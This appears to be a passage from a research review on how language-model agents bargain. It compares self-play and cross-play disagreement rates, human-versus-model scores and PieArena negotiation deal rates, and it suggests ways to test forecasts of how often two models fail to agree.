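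Unreadable answers also affect the comparison. Qwen3 30B reached the best outcome in 43% of the self-play scenarios where both answers were readable, but in only 33% when the researchers counted unreadable answers as failures. For a model like this, the result of a test of bargaining forecasts could depend on how the experimenter treats such answers.

### Recorded choices by people

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* scores the recorded choices of 93 university students in the Bargaining Table, a game in which players divide disks, against those of two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

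With the basic prompt, both models averaged about 28.5 points. Their human counterparts earned 32.0 against the larger model but only 18.8 against the smaller one. The models would have seemed equally good at avoiding disputes if judged only by their own scores.

The combined scores reveal the difference. An agreed disk adds its full value to the combined score, while a disputed one costs the two players 40% of its value between them, so the combined score is

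total value − 1.4 × value in dispute.

The larger model and its counterparts earned 60.6 points together, and the smaller model and its counterparts earned 47.3. If both models played the same boards, this 13.3-point gap means that games with the smaller model had about 9.5 more points in dispute.

The smaller model's pairings wasted far more. However, this is only a prediction about live play, because students who knew they were facing an AI might have claimed different disks.

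### Agents that agree with their copies

Before the recent work on language models, researchers knew that agents can agree in self-play but fail to agree in cross-play. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny and colleagues studied learning agents in games with several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. They argued that methods that normally lead to cooperation can fail when agents learn different standards of fairness. Agents that could adapt to more than one standard cooperated more, but there was a trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit.

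Two agents with cooperative standards can fail to agree in the demand game, even if each always reaches a deal with its own copy. Suppose one agent always demands 50 of the 100 tokens, while the other believes that whichever player the rules name first should get 70. When the second agent is named first, it demands 70 against the other's 50, and both get nothing. When it is named second, it demands 30, so they reach a deal and leave 20 tokens unclaimed. If each is named first equally often, they disagree in half of their games. Their solo demands in each role predict this rate exactly, although both have a self-play failure rate of zero.

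*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson et al., 2024) tested six language models in both self-play and cross-play. Cooperative bargaining games were the hardest for the models, and even the strongest model sometimes lost to weaker opponents. Those models are now far out of date, but comparing the two settings is still useful because self-play alone would not reveal clashes like the one between 50–50 and 70–30.

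### Real matches in the demand game

Affonso's project comes closest to a test of the method, because 16 models played the demand game against each other. The article and its supplement report the models' average demands, which range from 32% to 51% of the pie, but they don't report a disagreement rate for any pair, and the averages aren't enough to calculate one.

Affonso has published the choices round by round, and these could be used to test forecasts of disagreement. In the first round, a model has no history to react to, and the rules describe its opponent only as another player. Each model should have 75 first-round demands from cross-play, five against each of the 15 others. To forecast how often two models disagree, an analyst could take the 70 demands that each made against the remaining models, pair one model's demands with the other's, and compare the resulting disagreement rate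 with the rate in the pair's own five games.

Five games give a very imprecise estimate of a single pair's disagreement rate. If the true rate is 31%, the standard error is 21 points. If results within a game have a correlation of 0.5, using all ten rounds would reduce this only to about 15 points. But the 120 pairs have 600 first rounds in total, which is enough to measure the average excess to within about 2 points. An analyst could also check whether pairs with high forecasts disagree more often than the rest.

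The first-round forecasts should be accurate because the models have no information about each other. The analyst could repeat the calculation for the fifth and tenth rounds, using each model's demands against the other models in that round. Pairs that disagree less than forecast in later rounds are probably adapting or taking turns, while pairs that disagree more may be responding to high demands with high demands. Because the history is visible to the models, the dataset is a poor source of solo distributions but useful for studying these reactions.

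Some matchings may have fewer than five trials. The paper gives 54,560 trials for the part of the project that includes cross-play, but only 51,906 for the whole project. An analyst would need to count the games for each pair before relying on the design.

Affonso compared self-play with cross-play in the cooperation games. Most models cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less often, and cooperative models cooperated less when paired with models that defected. The larger Llama and Qwen models, for example, changed their choices when paired with an 8B model. Reconstructing cross-play from self-play would therefore have predicted too much cooperation in these repeated games. In *GT-HarmBench*, by contrast, cross-play results are worse even though every model's choices stay the same.

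Models that retaliate in the cooperation games may yield in the demand game, so reconstructed forecasts would not necessarily be too optimistic about bargaining. The published choices could show whether these models yield.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* has many more demands from each model, with 800 trials in its version of the game. These demands could help estimate response curves under that game's payment rule, but they can't be used to check a forecast for a pair because no two models play each other.

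### Deal rates in realistic negotiations

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports observed failure rates for a richer kind of bargaining. In it, 13 language models negotiated in scenarios adapted from business school courses. The cross-play scenarios were a job offer, the price of a contractor's work and a licence for an invention. The two sides exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each had a private alternative to fall back on if the talks failed. Every pair of models negotiated each scenario six times in each of the two role assignments, for a total of 36 negotiations per pair and 432 per model.

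Without extra tools, the models reached a deal in 78.9% to 96.5% of their negotiations. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5 reached deals most often, while ERNIE-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so least often.

All three scenarios allowed deals that were better for both sides than walking away. Forecasting from the limits in the instructions would therefore have given a failure rate of zero, but the models failed to reach a deal in 3.5% to 21.1% of cases. Some may have run out of rounds, and others may have held out for a better deal. The models also accepted deals that broke their limits. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, about 5% of ERNIE-4.5's outcomes left a side worse off than walking away would have.

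The models that claimed the largest shares were not necessarily the ones that failed to reach a deal most often. GPT-5 captured 58% of the gains on average, the largest share of any model, and still had one of the highest deal rates. In a one-shot game, demanding more can only increase an agent's risk of disagreement if its opponents' demands stay the same. When agents can talk and make concessions, a skilled one can start with a high demand, learn what the other side will accept and settle in time, so its average share is a poor predictor of how often it will fail to reach a deal.

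When two copies of the same model negotiated in self-play, they reached a deal in 240 of 260 negotiations (92%). Gemini-2.5-Flash reached a deal in all 20 of its self-play negotiations but in only 84% of its cross-play negotiations. This difference could come from the task, because self-play used a different job-offer scenario. Zhu and colleagues had also screened the models partly by whether they could complete a self-play negotiation in that scenario, which favoured models that agree with their copies there.

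A model's deal rate could change considerably with the software around it. Zhu and colleagues repeated the negotiations after giving the agents tools for tracking the talks and planning strategy. Grok-3's failure rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, while Claude-Opus-4.5's fell from 6.5% to 5.3%. A forecast for agents with these tools would therefore be doubtful if it relied on solo records collected without them.

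Claude-Opus-4.5 reached a deal in 93.5% of its negotiations, but only 68% of its outputs met the required format. Many of the invalid outputs had a correct agreement with extra text around it. In actual use, a system that rejected such outputs would record many more failures than the deal rate implies.

Business students also negotiated with GPT-5, reaching a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions over a property's price and 92.7% of 55 sessions over a job offer. These rates are slightly below GPT-5's 96.1% with other models, but the scenarios and settings differed, so the difference is weak evidence that people and models fail to agree more often than models do with each other.

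The cross-play results suggest a stronger baseline than the average failure rate. If each model adds a fixed amount to the failure rate of every pair it joins, its average over 12 opponents is enough to estimate that amount. Suppose the overall failure rate is 8%. ERNIE-4.5, with a rate of 21.1%, would then add about 14 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with a rate of 15.7%, would add about 8. Together they should fail in about 31% of their negotiations. With 36 negotiations, the standard error would be about 8 points, small enough to distinguish 31% from 8%. A forecast from solo records would be useful if it came close to this estimate without using any cross-play.
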